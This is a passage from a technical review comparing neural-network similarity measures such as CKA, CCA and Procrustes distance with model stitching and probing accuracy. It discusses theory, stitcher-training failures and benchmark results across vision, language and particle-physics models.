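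Agreement for the other sources fell in the expected order, with SimCLR lower than a change of random start. This matters for Bansal and colleagues' SimCLR comparison, in which CKA was low but stitching worked. They concluded that the differences were superficial, which may be true of performance on CIFAR-10. But a SimCLR network and a supervised one seem to differ more in what they ignore than two supervised networks do. The low CKA score doesn't prove this, but it no longer looks like a plain mistake.

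On ordinary images, direct matching also gave high similarity at deep layers for the source that relied on added pixels. So although it usually keeps the activations normal, as Balogh and Jelasity found, it doesn't reliably detect that two networks use different cues.

In a second test, the source was trained on ten ImageNet classes. Only the stitcher's training images contained the shortcut pixels, so neither network had ever seen them. Athanasiadis and colleagues then swapped the pixel patterns between classes and measured how far agreement fell. All the ordinary methods exploited the shortcut to some degree. Stitchers fitted on artificial images showed a much smaller drop, often close to zero.

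They also re-examined Balogh and Jelasity's 2023 claim that networks trained to resist adversarial attacks are functionally similar to ordinary ones. Ordinary stitching again made the two kinds of network look compatible on normal images, but invariance-aware stitching revealed clear differences. Two robust networks were the most similar pair, which fits the earlier finding by Jones, Springer and colleagues that similarity increases with robustness. The main results also held for other designs, including two Transformers, and for a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

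Still, this test is strict, and a low result isn't always informative. Two networks might use the same visible features in photographs and still react differently to faint patterns in the artificial images. The method can also fail for technical reasons. When Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched a large Transformer to itself and trained the stitcher to match its final outputs, training didn't find the obvious solution, which was to change nothing. They acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to show which version of stitching is right.

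They found that CKA also misses differences on ordinary images and detects more of them on the artificial ones. They still prefer stitching because its results are easier to interpret.

### Failures caused by how the stitcher was trained

The accuracy of a stitched network depends on the stitcher that training happens to find. If this stitcher is $\hat T$, and $\mathrm{acc}(T)$ is the accuracy with stitcher $T$, then

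$$\mathrm{acc}(\hat T)\le\max_T\,\mathrm{acc}(T)$$

where the maximum is over all stitchers of the permitted kind. The measured accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the best possible accuracy, and the stitching penalty is an upper bound on the lowest possible penalty.

The gap can be large, because gradient training can end in a local minimum, where no small change improves the stitcher even though a very different stitcher would do better. Smith and colleagues cite Csiszárik and colleagues' finding that different starting points can give very different penalties. Smith and colleagues saw something similar when they fed clustered noise into VGG19, a convolutional design without shortcut connections. For the network that did worst at an early layer, retraining the stitcher from different random weights gave accuracies from 40% to 80%.

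How the stitcher is trained matters even more for large models. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai and colleagues stitched vision models that differed in their training data and objectives. Their main experiments joined the lower layers of DINOv2 to the upper layers of SigLIP2, both 24-layer Transformers, using a small two-layer network as the stitcher. The task was to classify satellite images. The table gives the accuracy for three ways of training the same kind of stitcher.

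| Training | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 25.1% | 39.4% | 62.3% | 68.6% |
| Match SigLIP2 at the stitched layer, then task loss | 33.1% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 70.3% |
| Match SigLIP2's final features, then task loss | 51.7% | 59.8% | 68.0% | 71.8% |

A linear probe on the final features of the intact SigLIP2 reached 53.5%. DINOv2's second layer looks clearly incompatible with SigLIP2 if the stitch is trained only on task loss, but the stitched model comes within 2 points of the probe if the stitch is trained on final features first. At layer 6, adding this first stage raises the stitched model from well below the probe to above it.

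Mai and colleagues suggest that task-loss training fails at early layers because its signal has to pass back through many frozen layers to reach the stitcher. Matching activations at the stitched layer left only a tiny error there, but a much larger one in the final features, probably because the frozen layers amplified it.

The type of stitcher could also determine the result. With a linear stitcher, DINOv2's second layer reached only 26.1%, about half its result with the two-layer network. In the opposite direction, from SigLIP2 to DINOv2, a linear stitcher reached 50.3% at the same depth. At layer 22, the choice of stitcher made little difference in either direction. The standard affine stitcher could therefore fail at an early layer where a slightly more flexible one would succeed.

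A more flexible stitcher can also learn some of the task itself, especially since neither model was trained on satellite images. As a control, Mai and colleagues stitched each model to itself, using the same kind of stitcher and training. At layer 22, this gave 69.9% for DINOv2 and 68.9% for SigLIP2, compared with 71.8% and 72.2% for the two mixed combinations. Most of the improvement over a linear probe came from adapting to the task, and a few points seem to come from combining the models. Mai and colleagues also trained stitchers on 1.1 million general images without labels. A linear probe on the stitched model then did about as well as when the stitcher had learned from the satellite images, which suggests that the match between the two models isn't specific to one task.

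Their control also shows that the improved training still doesn't find the best stitcher. When they stitched DINOv2 to itself at layer 6, accuracy was 41.5%, but a linear probe on the intact model reached 46.7%. A stitcher that passed the activations on almost unchanged should have done at least as well as the probe.

The failure with CLIP as the source is more convincing. This older model, trained on images and captions, didn't work well when it supplied the lower layers to stronger models, although it did well as a receiver. Mai and colleagues suggest that its layers discard information that the stronger models can't recover. Poor training is a less likely explanation, because the same procedure worked when other models supplied the lower layers.

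## Whether a similarity score predicts a successful stitch

Calculating a similarity score takes much less compute than training a stitcher, so it would be useful if the score predicted how well two layers stitch together. Almudévar and Ortega offer a theory of when it should. They prove that stitching must succeed if a permitted map can reconstruct each representation exactly from the other, and that it can also succeed when no such map exists. But the proof doesn't cover scores that are high but imperfect, which researchers normally get when they compare two different networks.

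### Usable information

Ordinary information theory measures what a variable reveals to an observer with unlimited computing power. Usable information, which Almudévar and Ortega take from earlier work, measures what an observer can extract with a fixed family of predictors $\mathcal V$, such as all linear classifiers. For a representation $Z$ and a label $Y$, the lowest average loss within the family is

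$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log f[Z](Y)\big]$$

where $f[Z](Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the correct label. Usable information, written $I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y)$, is the amount by which seeing $Z$ lowers this loss, compared with the best that the family can do without seeing anything.

With ten equally common classes, the best prediction made without seeing $Z$ has a loss of $\log 10$, or about 2.3. If the best linear classifier on $Z$ has a loss of 0.3, then $Z$ has 2.0 units of linearly usable information. A layer can determine the label completely and still have almost no linearly usable information, if a linear classifier can barely separate the classes.

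The conditional version, $I_{\mathcal V}(Z_2\to Y\mid Z_1)$, measures what a second representation adds for an observer who already has the first. It equals the lowest loss with $Z_1$ alone minus the lowest loss with both.

To apply this to stitching, let $Z_1$ be the source's layer, $Z_2$ the receiver's layer and $h_2$ the receiver's upper layers. Almudévar and Ortega put only two kinds of predictor in the family: $h_2$ itself, and $h_2$ preceded by a permitted stitcher $s$. An observer with $Z_1$ alone has to use a stitched network. An observer with both can use either the stitched network or the intact receiver, whichever has the lower loss. Writing $\mathcal L$ for average loss, this gives

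$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z_2\to Y\mid Z_1)=\max\Big(0,\ \inf_{s}\mathcal L(h_2\circ s)-\mathcal L(h_2)\Big)$$

The loss that stitching adds measures how much label information usable by the receiver's upper layers is present in the receiver's layer but missing from the source's. If the intact receiver has a loss of 0.30 and the best stitched network has a loss of 0.45, the missing information is 0.15.

This result follows almost directly from the choice of family, so it is more an interpretation of stitching than a discovery about it. It does explain why stitching in one direction isn't enough. A gap of zero means that the source has all the label information the receiver can use, but the reverse may not be true.

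Almudévar and Ortega prove a similar equivalence for ordinary information, assuming that each network's upper layers make the best possible predictions and that the stitcher can be any function. Real networks don't meet these conditions. The definition also depends on which images the researcher uses. On the earlier images in which each digit had its own colour, a colour detector and a shape detector would count as functionally similar, so the theory doesn't solve the problem of networks that rely on different cues.

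### From reconstruction to stitching

The theory defines representational similarity in the same way, but with the whole input in place of the label. Two layers are representationally similar if neither contains information about the input that the other lacks. Because the label is a function of the input, this is the strictest form of functional similarity, and the requirement is weaker for coarser tasks.

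Almudévar and Ortega used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 broader groups, to test the effect of a coarser task. They kept the networks trained on the 100 classes and fitted a new linear classifier for the 20 groups. For the same pair of layers, relative accuracy on the coarse task was almost always at least as high as on the fine one. The rare exceptions occurred at high similarity, and they attribute these to noise in training. The overall result makes sense because a classifier can still label oaks and maples as trees when a layer no longer distinguishes between them. A similarity score would be the same for both tasks, so it can't predict both results.

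To turn the definition into a score, they assume deterministic encoders, meaning that the same input always produces the same activations. They also treat reconstruction errors as Gaussian with a fixed variance, which makes the missing information proportional to the squared error. The score is then

$$S(Z_1\to Z_2)=1-\frac{\inf_{\psi}\mathbb E\lVert Z_2-\psi(Z_1)\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Z_2)}$$

where $\psi$ ranges over the permitted maps. With affine maps, this is the $R^2$ of direct matching. The final score is the lower of the values for the two directions.

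If a permitted map $\psi$ reconstructs the receiver's layer exactly, so that $Z_2=\psi(Z_1)$, then using $\psi$ as the stitcher guarantees a successful stitch. For every input, $h_2(\psi(z_1))=h_2(z_2)$, so the stitched network gives exactly the receiver's outputs. The formal version of this result requires that applying one permitted function after another is also permitted (closure under composition). A successful stitch doesn't guarantee that reconstruction is possible, because a network can do its task without the information that reconstruction requires.

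Almudévar and Ortega tested 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 networks and counted a stitch as successful if its relative accuracy was above 0.95. For a receiver that is right 90% of the time, this allows accuracy to fall to 85.5%. As the reconstruction score approached 1, so did the proportion of successful stitches, for rotations, rotations with scaling, and affine maps. Many pairs with low scores were also stitched successfully.

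That result is less impressive at the highest scores than it looks. Judging by the number of pairs, the study trained one network of each design on each dataset, then paired every layer with every layer, including itself. In 353 of these pairs, a layer is stitched to itself, so the reconstruction score is 1 by definition and the stitcher only has to learn to change nothing. With only one network per design and dataset, the study also had no pairs of networks that differed only in their random initialization, which is the most common comparison in other studies.

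Almudévar and Ortega then checked whether standard similarity scores track the reconstruction score for rotations with scaling, using only the fully connected networks, which account for 2,205 of the pairs. The fit was close for CKA ($R^2$ of 0.937) and for representational similarity analysis (0.912), a method from neuroscience that compares how two systems rank the distances between inputs. SVCCA fit less well (0.650), probably because it discards the smaller components. So CKA was a good substitute for the reconstruction score on these networks, but whether it predicts stitching depends on how much a good but imperfect reconstruction guarantees.

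### Why a high score isn't enough

A high similarity score guarantees very little about whether a stitch will succeed. In the earlier example, the coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, and the label depends only on the coordinate with variance 1. The reconstruction score is 100/101 in one direction and 1 in the other, so the symmetric score is 0.990. But the stitched network performs at chance, and its relative accuracy of 0.5 is well below the threshold of 0.95.

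A stronger guarantee needs an assumption about the receiver. Suppose that moving an activation by a distance $d$ can change the loss by at most $\kappa d$. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz. The loss that stitching adds then has an upper limit:

$$\inf_s\mathcal L(h_2\circ s)-\mathcal L(h_2)\ \le\ \kappa\sqrt{(1-S)\,\mathrm{Var}(Z_2)}$$

where $S$ is the reconstruction score from source to receiver. In the example, $1-S$ is 1/101 and the variance is 101, so the limit is $\kappa$. The receiver has to switch its answer as soon as the small coordinate crosses zero, which makes $\kappa$ very large, and the limit rules out nothing. Even if $\kappa$ were only 1, we would need a score of about 0.9999 to be sure that stitching added no more than 0.1 to the loss.

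*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) bounds the added loss in terms of kernel alignment, which becomes CKA when the data are centred. The bound also requires the Lipschitz condition when the receiver's upper layers are nonlinear. No similarity score includes $\kappa$, because $\kappa$ is a property of the upper layers and the scores are computed without them.

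### CKA as an average over many tasks

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that CKA and CCA measure how well linear decoders for two networks agree, averaged over many tasks. A stitching test uses only one task, and a high CKA does not guarantee that the decoders agree on that task.

In their analysis, a task is a list $z$ of target values, one for each input. For each network, they choose the linear decoder whose output best matches $z$, minus a penalty. If the penalty is on the size of the decoder's weights, the best weights for $X$ are proportional to $X^\top z$, and the output is proportional to $XX^\top z$. The output for $Y$ is likewise proportional to $YY^\top z$. The dot product of these two outputs measures their agreement:

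$$z^\top XX^\top YY^\top z$$

Averaging over random tasks in which every target has variance 1 and the targets for different inputs are uncorrelated gives $\mathrm{Tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)$. This equals $\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2$, the numerator of CKA. Dividing it by the geometric mean of the corresponding values for each network with itself gives CKA.

The same average gives CCA if the penalty is on the size of the decoder's output instead of its weights. For two networks of equal width, the result is the mean squared canonical correlation. This difference in penalty explains why CKA favours high-variance directions and CCA doesn't. A decoder can get a strong signal from a high-variance direction with small weights, so those directions dominate when the penalty is on weights. A penalty on the output removes that advantage.

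In the low-variance example, let $z$ be the label. The layer without the small coordinate has no linear correlation with $z$, so its decoder outputs zero and the agreement for this task is zero. CKA is still 0.99995 because the large coordinate dominates the average over random tasks.

The random tasks are also unlike real ones. Because their targets are uncorrelated, two nearly identical photographs are no more likely to have similar targets than two unrelated ones. Harvey and colleagues give a formula for other distributions of tasks and suggest that fixing a task could be useful when researchers have a specific hypothesis. That would bring the score closer to stitching, but it would still be based on a linear decoder, whereas a stitched network uses all of the receiver's remaining layers. The paper also gives a formula for the task on which two networks agree least. With centred data,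 a target that is the same for every input always gives an agreement of zero. The minimum can therefore never be positive, even for identical networks, so it wouldn't be a safer measure.

Procrustes distance is stricter than these averages. Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance, after suitable normalization, guarantees a small average difference between the decoders' outputs. The reverse holds only if the two networks' similarity matrices differ in few dimensions. With the normalization they use, the average difference can be as large as 1.41 when the effective number of those dimensions is 2, the minimum, but can't exceed 0.2 when that number is 100, even if the Procrustes distance is at its maximum. A small average difference doesn't rule out a large difference on the particular task of interest.

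### Networks with the same function and different representations

If CKA averages over tasks that a network never has to do, then training on one task may leave its value largely undetermined. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove this for two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough to describe every optimal solution with a formula. Such a network computes

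$$\hat y=W_2W_1x$$

and its hidden representation is $h=W_1x$. As in the earlier argument for CCA, an invertible linear change to this layer doesn't alter the output if the next layer's weights compensate. The hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task, as long as $W_2$ cancels their effect. With the inputs in the columns of $X$, the possible hidden representations for an optimal network are

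$$H=Q\sqrt S\,V^\top X+\Gamma P_iX$$

The first term contains the input directions that matter for the task, and $S$ and $V$ come from the least-squares solution. The second term contains the irrelevant directions, which $P_i$ selects. $Q$ can be any matrix with independent columns, and $\Gamma$ is free apart from a condition that keeps the two terms separable. This leaves so much freedom that Braun and colleagues could arrange the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant while the network still did its task perfectly.

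They didn't test stitching, but we can work out the result for these networks. Take a source with output weights $W_2$ and a receiver with output weights $W_2'$, both optimal for the same task, and let the stitcher be $T=W_2'^{+}W_2$. On the training inputs,

$$W_2'\,T\,h=W_2'W_2'^{+}(W_2h)=W_2h$$

The last step holds because both networks give the same outputs, so the receiver can produce $W_2h$. The stitch is therefore perfect in both directions, however different the hidden layers are. It computes the source's output and converts it into activations that make the receiver give the same output. Stitchers succeeded with random clusters in a similar way.

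Braun and colleagues also describe networks with similar representations and different functions, where "function" means the final output. This can happen because $W_2$ can change while $W_1$ stays the same. Stitching still works when $W_1$ is the same, because it replaces only the layers below the stitch, and two identical hidden layers can always replace each other.

To test standard comparisons, one study moved networks at random through the space of optimal solutions and measured how well a linear map could predict one hidden layer from another. The $R^2$ depended less on whether two networks computed the same function than on whether their hidden layers included irrelevant information. It was lowest when the map predicted a layer with irrelevant information from one without it, even when both networks computed the same function and a stitcher between those layers would have worked perfectly.

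Similarity does become informative for one special type of solution, which minimizes

$$\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$$

If two solutions both minimize a penalty on large hidden activations and large output weights, their hidden layers differ only by a rotation or reflection, so their CKA is 1. These solutions also best withstand random noise in the weights. Robustness to input noise and low error on new data don't force hidden layers to match in this way, because both depend only on the product $W_2W_1$.

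Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units, trained on handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden activations into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted class for any training image. But they had to search for that arrangement, whereas ordinary training from small initial weights had produced a representation that reflected the classes. This may help explain why CKA often gives sensible results for networks that differ only in their random initial weights, although a network can do the task well without such a representation.

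### Choosing layers to stitch

In practice, a score only has to be accurate enough to pick good places to stitch. Rai and Ganguly (2026) provide a test case from particle physics in *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits*. They stitched together two networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles from a collision, by whether a top quark produced them. ParT takes every particle in the jet as input. Lund-ParT has almost the same architecture but receives only a partial history of how the jet split up.

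As the stitch between Lund-ParT and ParT moved deeper, CKA between the two models rose from 0.759 to 0.934 and SVCCA rose from 0.804 to 0.872, but performance hardly changed when Lund-ParT was the source. At a threshold that accepted half of the real top-quark jets, the stitched network wrongly accepted one in 128 of the other jets at the shallowest stitch and one in 136 at the deepest. ParT alone wrongly accepted one in 291. Lund-ParT's layers lacked information that ParT normally uses, and the higher scores at deeper stitches didn't show that the deeper layers had recovered it.

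In the opposite direction, performance did rise with CKA, from 20% to 91% of ParT's own. But it also rose from 29% to 93% when Rai and Ganguly stitched ParT to itself, where CKA is 1 at every depth. The stitcher passes on a single vector summarizing the jet, while the receiver's layers normally process a whole sequence of particles. This mismatch probably explains the rise, since it does less harm when fewer of those layers remain. Someone comparing CKA with stitching performance at different depths could easily mistake this effect for a real relationship between the two.

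The choice of performance measure mattered even more. AUC, a common measure of how well a classifier ranks examples, stayed within about 1% of ParT's own value for every stitch from Lund-ParT to ParT. All of these stitches pass a threshold of 0.95 by that measure, but they kept less than half of ParT's performance on the stricter measure.

Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *KLAS*, compared several ways of choosing where to stitch. Their aim was to combine small and large networks into new ones with intermediate computing costs. They put a linear probe after every block of each network, and compared the probes' predicted class probabilities using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For source block $i$ and receiver block $j$, their stitch score is

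$$\Gamma(i,j)=\frac{\text{divergence between the probes at } i \text{ and } j}{\text{divergence between the receiver's probes at } j \text{ and } j+1}$$

A lower ratio is better. The numerator is small if the two blocks support similar predictions. The denominator is large if the receiver's next block changes its predictions a lot, which Sanyal and colleagues take as a sign that this block can absorb a mismatch.

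The table gives their results for Swin, a family of vision Transformers in three sizes. "Overlap" is the proportion of a reference set of good stitches that each method found. "Area" is the area under the curve of accuracy against computation for the stitches each method chose. The last column is the correlation with the accuracy lost by stitching.

| Method | Overlap | Area | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
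| CKA | 5.5% | 0.8124 | 0.28 |
| Squared difference between activations | 27.8% | 0.7564 | 0.42 |
| Loss of the source's probe | 22.2% | 0.8023 | not given |
| Error left after direct matching | 33.3% | 0.7642 | not given |
| SN-Net, an earlier system with fixed rules | 61.1% | 0.8345 | not given |
| Method based on KL divergence | 88.9% | 0.8950 | 0.84 |

CKA does badly on overlap and correlation, the first and last columns. The overlaps are all multiples of one eighteenth, so the reference set probably had 18 stitches, of which CKA found one. CKA's correlation of 0.28 means it accounts for about 8% of the variation in lost accuracy, compared with 71% for the stitch score. Higher CKA should go with smaller losses, so the positive figure is presumably an absolute value. By area, however, CKA beats direct matching and both of the other simple measures. The reference set came from applying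 fixed rules to the smallest and largest networks, not from trying every stitch, so a method could choose good stitches that are not in the set.

Sanyal and colleagues' large lead in area over SN-Net comes mostly from which networks they joined. SN-Net joins networks of neighbouring sizes, while they joined the smallest directly to the largest. When they restricted their method to SN-Net's pairs of networks, its area was 0.842, compared with 0.835 for SN-Net. Choosing blocks by the lowest KL divergence alone did worse than SN-Net's fixed rules, so similar predictions were not enough to choose blocks well either.

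These stitches also had much more training than usual. The accuracies were measured after 50 epochs of finetuning, which the paper describes in one place as training only the stitching layers and elsewhere as finetuning the stitched network. If the receiver's weights also changed, the results show which layers can learn to work together, which is a looser test than whether a frozen receiver can use the source. This may partly explain the contrast with *ReStNet*, which chooses stitching points by CKA and found that higher CKA tended to go with better accuracy.

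When Sanyal and colleagues retrained the probes on shuffled labels, the stitch score's correlation with lost accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.19, below that of CKA. When they computed CKA separately within each class and averaged the results, its correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.51. Much of the stitch score's advantage therefore comes from the task labels, which ordinary CKA doesn't use.

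## Testing measures against probing accuracy

Testing function with linear probes takes less compute than stitching because it requires only one small classifier per representation. Ding and colleagues used probes in the first of a series of benchmarks that test similarity measures against function. They treat a measure as a test of whether two representations are essentially the same or differ in some important way. A good measure needs sensitivity, meaning that it responds to changes that alter function, and specificity, meaning that it doesn't respond to other changes.

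One paper tested similarity measures against probing accuracy and found that CKA lacked sensitivity and PWCCA lacked specificity. It favoured Procrustes distance, but a later rerun on image networks did not support that preference.

### Two warm-up tests on BERT

Ding and colleagues began with two informal tests on BERT base, which has 12 layers of 768 units. In the specificity test, they assumed that a change of random seed is unimportant, because networks that differ only in their seed make very similar predictions on familiar data. For five pairs of models pretrained from different seeds, they measured the distance from each layer of one model to every layer of both. PWCCA failed the test because it put layer 7 of one model farther from layer 7 of the other than from any layer in its own network, so changing the seed affected the distance more than a large change of depth. CKA did better,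 and could tell the other network's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the same network. Procrustes distance could distinguish layers only when they were four or five apart.

In the sensitivity test, Ding and colleagues deleted a layer's principal components, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they used a linear probe to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (the SST-2 task). They counted a measure as detecting the deletions once its distance between the original layer and the reduced one exceeded its average distance between networks with different seeds. The table gives the results for BERT's last layer, where the probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion and chance is 50%.

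| Measure | Components deleted before it notices | Probing accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the change until only about 23 of the 768 components were left and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over chance. PWCCA detected it first, even though its large distances between seeds set a high threshold for detection.

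The formulas explain why CKA is slower than Procrustes distance. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of component $i$, let $K$ be the set of components that remain, and scale both versions of the layer to the same overall size, as Ding and colleagues do. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\in K}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}},\qquad d^2_{\text{Procrustes}}=2-2\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\in K}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}}$$

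CKA squares the variance of each component, so small components have little effect on the score. Suppose a layer has one component with variance 10 and ten with variance 1. Deleting the ten small ones removes half the total variance. CKA falls from 1 to 0.95, which is 5% of its range, while the squared Procrustes distance rises from 0 to 0.59, which is 29% of its range.

Mean CCA depends on which directions we average over. If we use only those of the narrower representation, as in the earlier examples, it stays at exactly 1 however many components we delete, because every remaining component correlates perfectly with itself. Ding and colleagues average over all the directions of the full layer, so the deleted ones presumably count as correlations of zero.

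### From intuition to rank correlation

Both tests rest on the assumption that seeds don't matter, which may be wrong. Ding and colleagues therefore replaced it with a measurement of function. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a set of representations that vary in some way, such as seed or depth.
2. Choose a functional quantity $f$, such as probing accuracy, and take the representation with the highest value as the reference, $A$.
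3. For every representation $B$ in the set, compute the functional difference $\lvert f(A)-f(B)\rvert$ and the distance $d(A,B)$ according to the measure being tested.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the functional differences and the distances.

The reference is the representation with the highest accuracy because a poor one could be far from all the others, including those that match its accuracy. Two poor networks may have the same accuracy but make different mistakes.

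A rank correlation compares only the order of two lists, which makes it suitable for quantities in different units. Take four representations and their differences from a reference:

| Representation | Accuracy lost | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1 point | 0.1 |
| C | 2 points | 0.3 |
| D | 5 points | 0.2 |
| E | 10 points | 0.4 |

Kendall's $\tau$ counts pairs. A pair is concordant if both lists put it in the same order and discordant if they don't. With $n$ items and no ties,

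$$\tau=\frac{\text{concordant pairs}-\text{discordant pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Of the six pairs here, only C and D are in the wrong order, so $\tau=(5-1)/6$, or 0.67. Spearman's $\rho$ (no relation to the canonical correlations $\rho_i$) uses the difference $\delta_i$ between an item's ranks in the two lists:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i\delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

C and D are each off by one rank, so $\rho=1-12/60$, or 0.8. Both statistics are 1 when the orders match, −1 when they are reversed, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Spearman's $\rho$ is usually higher than Kendall's $\tau$, so comparing one measure's $\rho$ with another's $\tau$ makes no sense.

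### The 2021 results

Ding and colleagues applied the procedure to BERT models and to ResNet-14s trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives Spearman's $\rho$ for each comparison, averaged over layers where they tested several separately. QNLI is a language task of judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and SVHN is a dataset of photographs of house numbers. The last column has gaps because some ResNet layers had more features than there were images, which makes PWCCA meaningless.

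| What varies | Functional quantity | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed and layer | QNLI probe | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| BERT: seed and layer | SST-2 probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| BERT: seed and deleted components | SST-2 probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| BERT: finetuning seed | accuracy on HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| BERT: pretraining and finetuning seeds | accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
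| BERT: pretraining and finetuning seeds | accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| ResNet: seed and layer | CIFAR-100 probe | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| ResNet: seed and layer | SVHN probe | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| ResNet: seed | accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

The figures for corrupted images come from the paper's appendix, since its summary table has two of them crossed.

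The first three rows confirm the warm-up tests. PWCCA is the weakest measure when seed and depth vary, and CKA is the weakest when components are missing. Procrustes distance has the highest correlation in only two of the nine rows, and both of those correlations are low. The argument for using it is that it is consistent, as it is a close second in almost all the other rows. Its average over the six language rows is also slightly higher, at 0.580 compared with 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA.

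The benchmark is less varied than one might expect from its 30,480 examples. Of these, 26,600 use corrupted images and come from the same 100 networks, each covered at 14 layers and under 19 types of corruption.

The highest correlations also come from changes that the researchers made in ordered steps. Probing accuracy depends strongly on depth, so a measure that only counted the layers between two representations would probably do well in the first two rows, and one that counted the deleted components would probably do well in the third. When only the seeds vary, the changes have no such order, and no correlation is above 0.57.

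### Predicting performance on unfamiliar data

The rows where only seeds vary test whether a measure can predict accuracy on data unlike the training data (out-of-distribution accuracy). Here $f$ describes the whole network, while each measure is still computed on one layer at a time.

For the HANS test, Ding and colleagues used 100 copies of BERT finetuned, like Brown and colleagues' models, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their finetuning seed and did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs. HANS contains pairs that a model can get wrong if it relies on shared words, such as "the lawyer saw the doctor" and "the doctor saw the lawyer". On pairs of this kind, where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

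All three measures correlated with these differences, although the researchers computed the measures only on ordinary sentences. So the representations of familiar inputs contained some information about how a model would behave on unfamiliar ones. This also weakens the assumption behind the specificity test, because a new seed can change a network's function considerably. PWCCA, which had seemed too sensitive to seeds, did best on HANS.

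CKA's correlation on HANS was lower on average, but it varied widely by layer. At layers 6 and 7, it was the highest of the three measures, at 0.64 and 0.66. At layer 12, it dropped to 0.19, compared with 0.47 for Procrustes distance and 0.57 for PWCCA. One plausible reason is that finetuning makes the predicted answer dominate the last layer's largest components. The models mostly agree on the answers for ordinary sentences, so a score based mainly on those components would show little difference between them.

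The other tests are much harder. For antonyms and numerical reasoning, Ding and colleagues trained 100 smaller BERT models, one for each combination of ten pretraining seeds and ten finetuning seeds. If a measure were unrelated to accuracy, Spearman's $\rho$ for 100 models would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The antonym correlations were small but above chance at most layers. On numerical reasoning, no measure did significantly better than chance at most layers. CKA reached about 0.25 at two of the eight layers, but a couple of high values aren't surprising among 24 correlations (three measures at eight layers). The models also share pretraining seeds, so the usual significance test overstates the significance of the correlations.

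Results were no better on corrupted images, where the correlation for Procrustes distance ranged from −0.23 to 0.17 depending on the type of corruption. Ding and colleagues offer these tests as a challenge for future measures. They suggest that accuracy may have varied too little between the models, or that it is hard to account for pretraining and finetuning differences at once. A low correlation may also sometimes be the right result, because a measure can correctly rate two networks' lower layers as similar even when their upper layers cause them to fail on different inputs.

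### The rerun with direct matching

Balogh and Jelasity repeated the sensitivity and specificity tests on image networks. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten ViT-Tis on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and five of each on ImageNet. Both tests used linear probe accuracy as the functional quantity. The sensitivity test replaced the activations of later blocks with approximations of lower and lower rank, and the specificity test compared all blocks across seeds.

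They added direct matching, which appears twice, as the accuracy of the stitched network and as the error left after fitting. The table gives Spearman's $\rho$ for some of their results, with "none" where the correlation wasn't significant.

| Test | Networks | CKA | PWCCA | Procrustes | Direct matching, accuracy | Direct matching, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
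| Sensitivity | ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Sensitivity | ResNet, ImageNet | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Sensitivity | ViT, ImageNet | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Specificity | ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | ViT, SVHN | 0.88 | 0.42 | none | 0.89 | 0.41 |
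| Specificity | ResNet, ImageNet | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.96 | none |
| Specificity | ViT, ImageNet | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

The paper's sensitivity result for ResNets on SVHN is unreliable because the appendix gives the same figures for one of the ResNet layers as for a different experiment.

CKA and PWCCA mostly show the same weaknesses as before. CKA is good at specificity but uneven at sensitivity, and PWCCA is the reverse. Procrustes distance no longer looks like a safe compromise. It matched CKA at 0.99 in the specificity test for ResNets on SVHN, but for Transformers on the same dataset it had no significant correlation with probing accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that its results are too inconsistent for it to be the preferred baseline.

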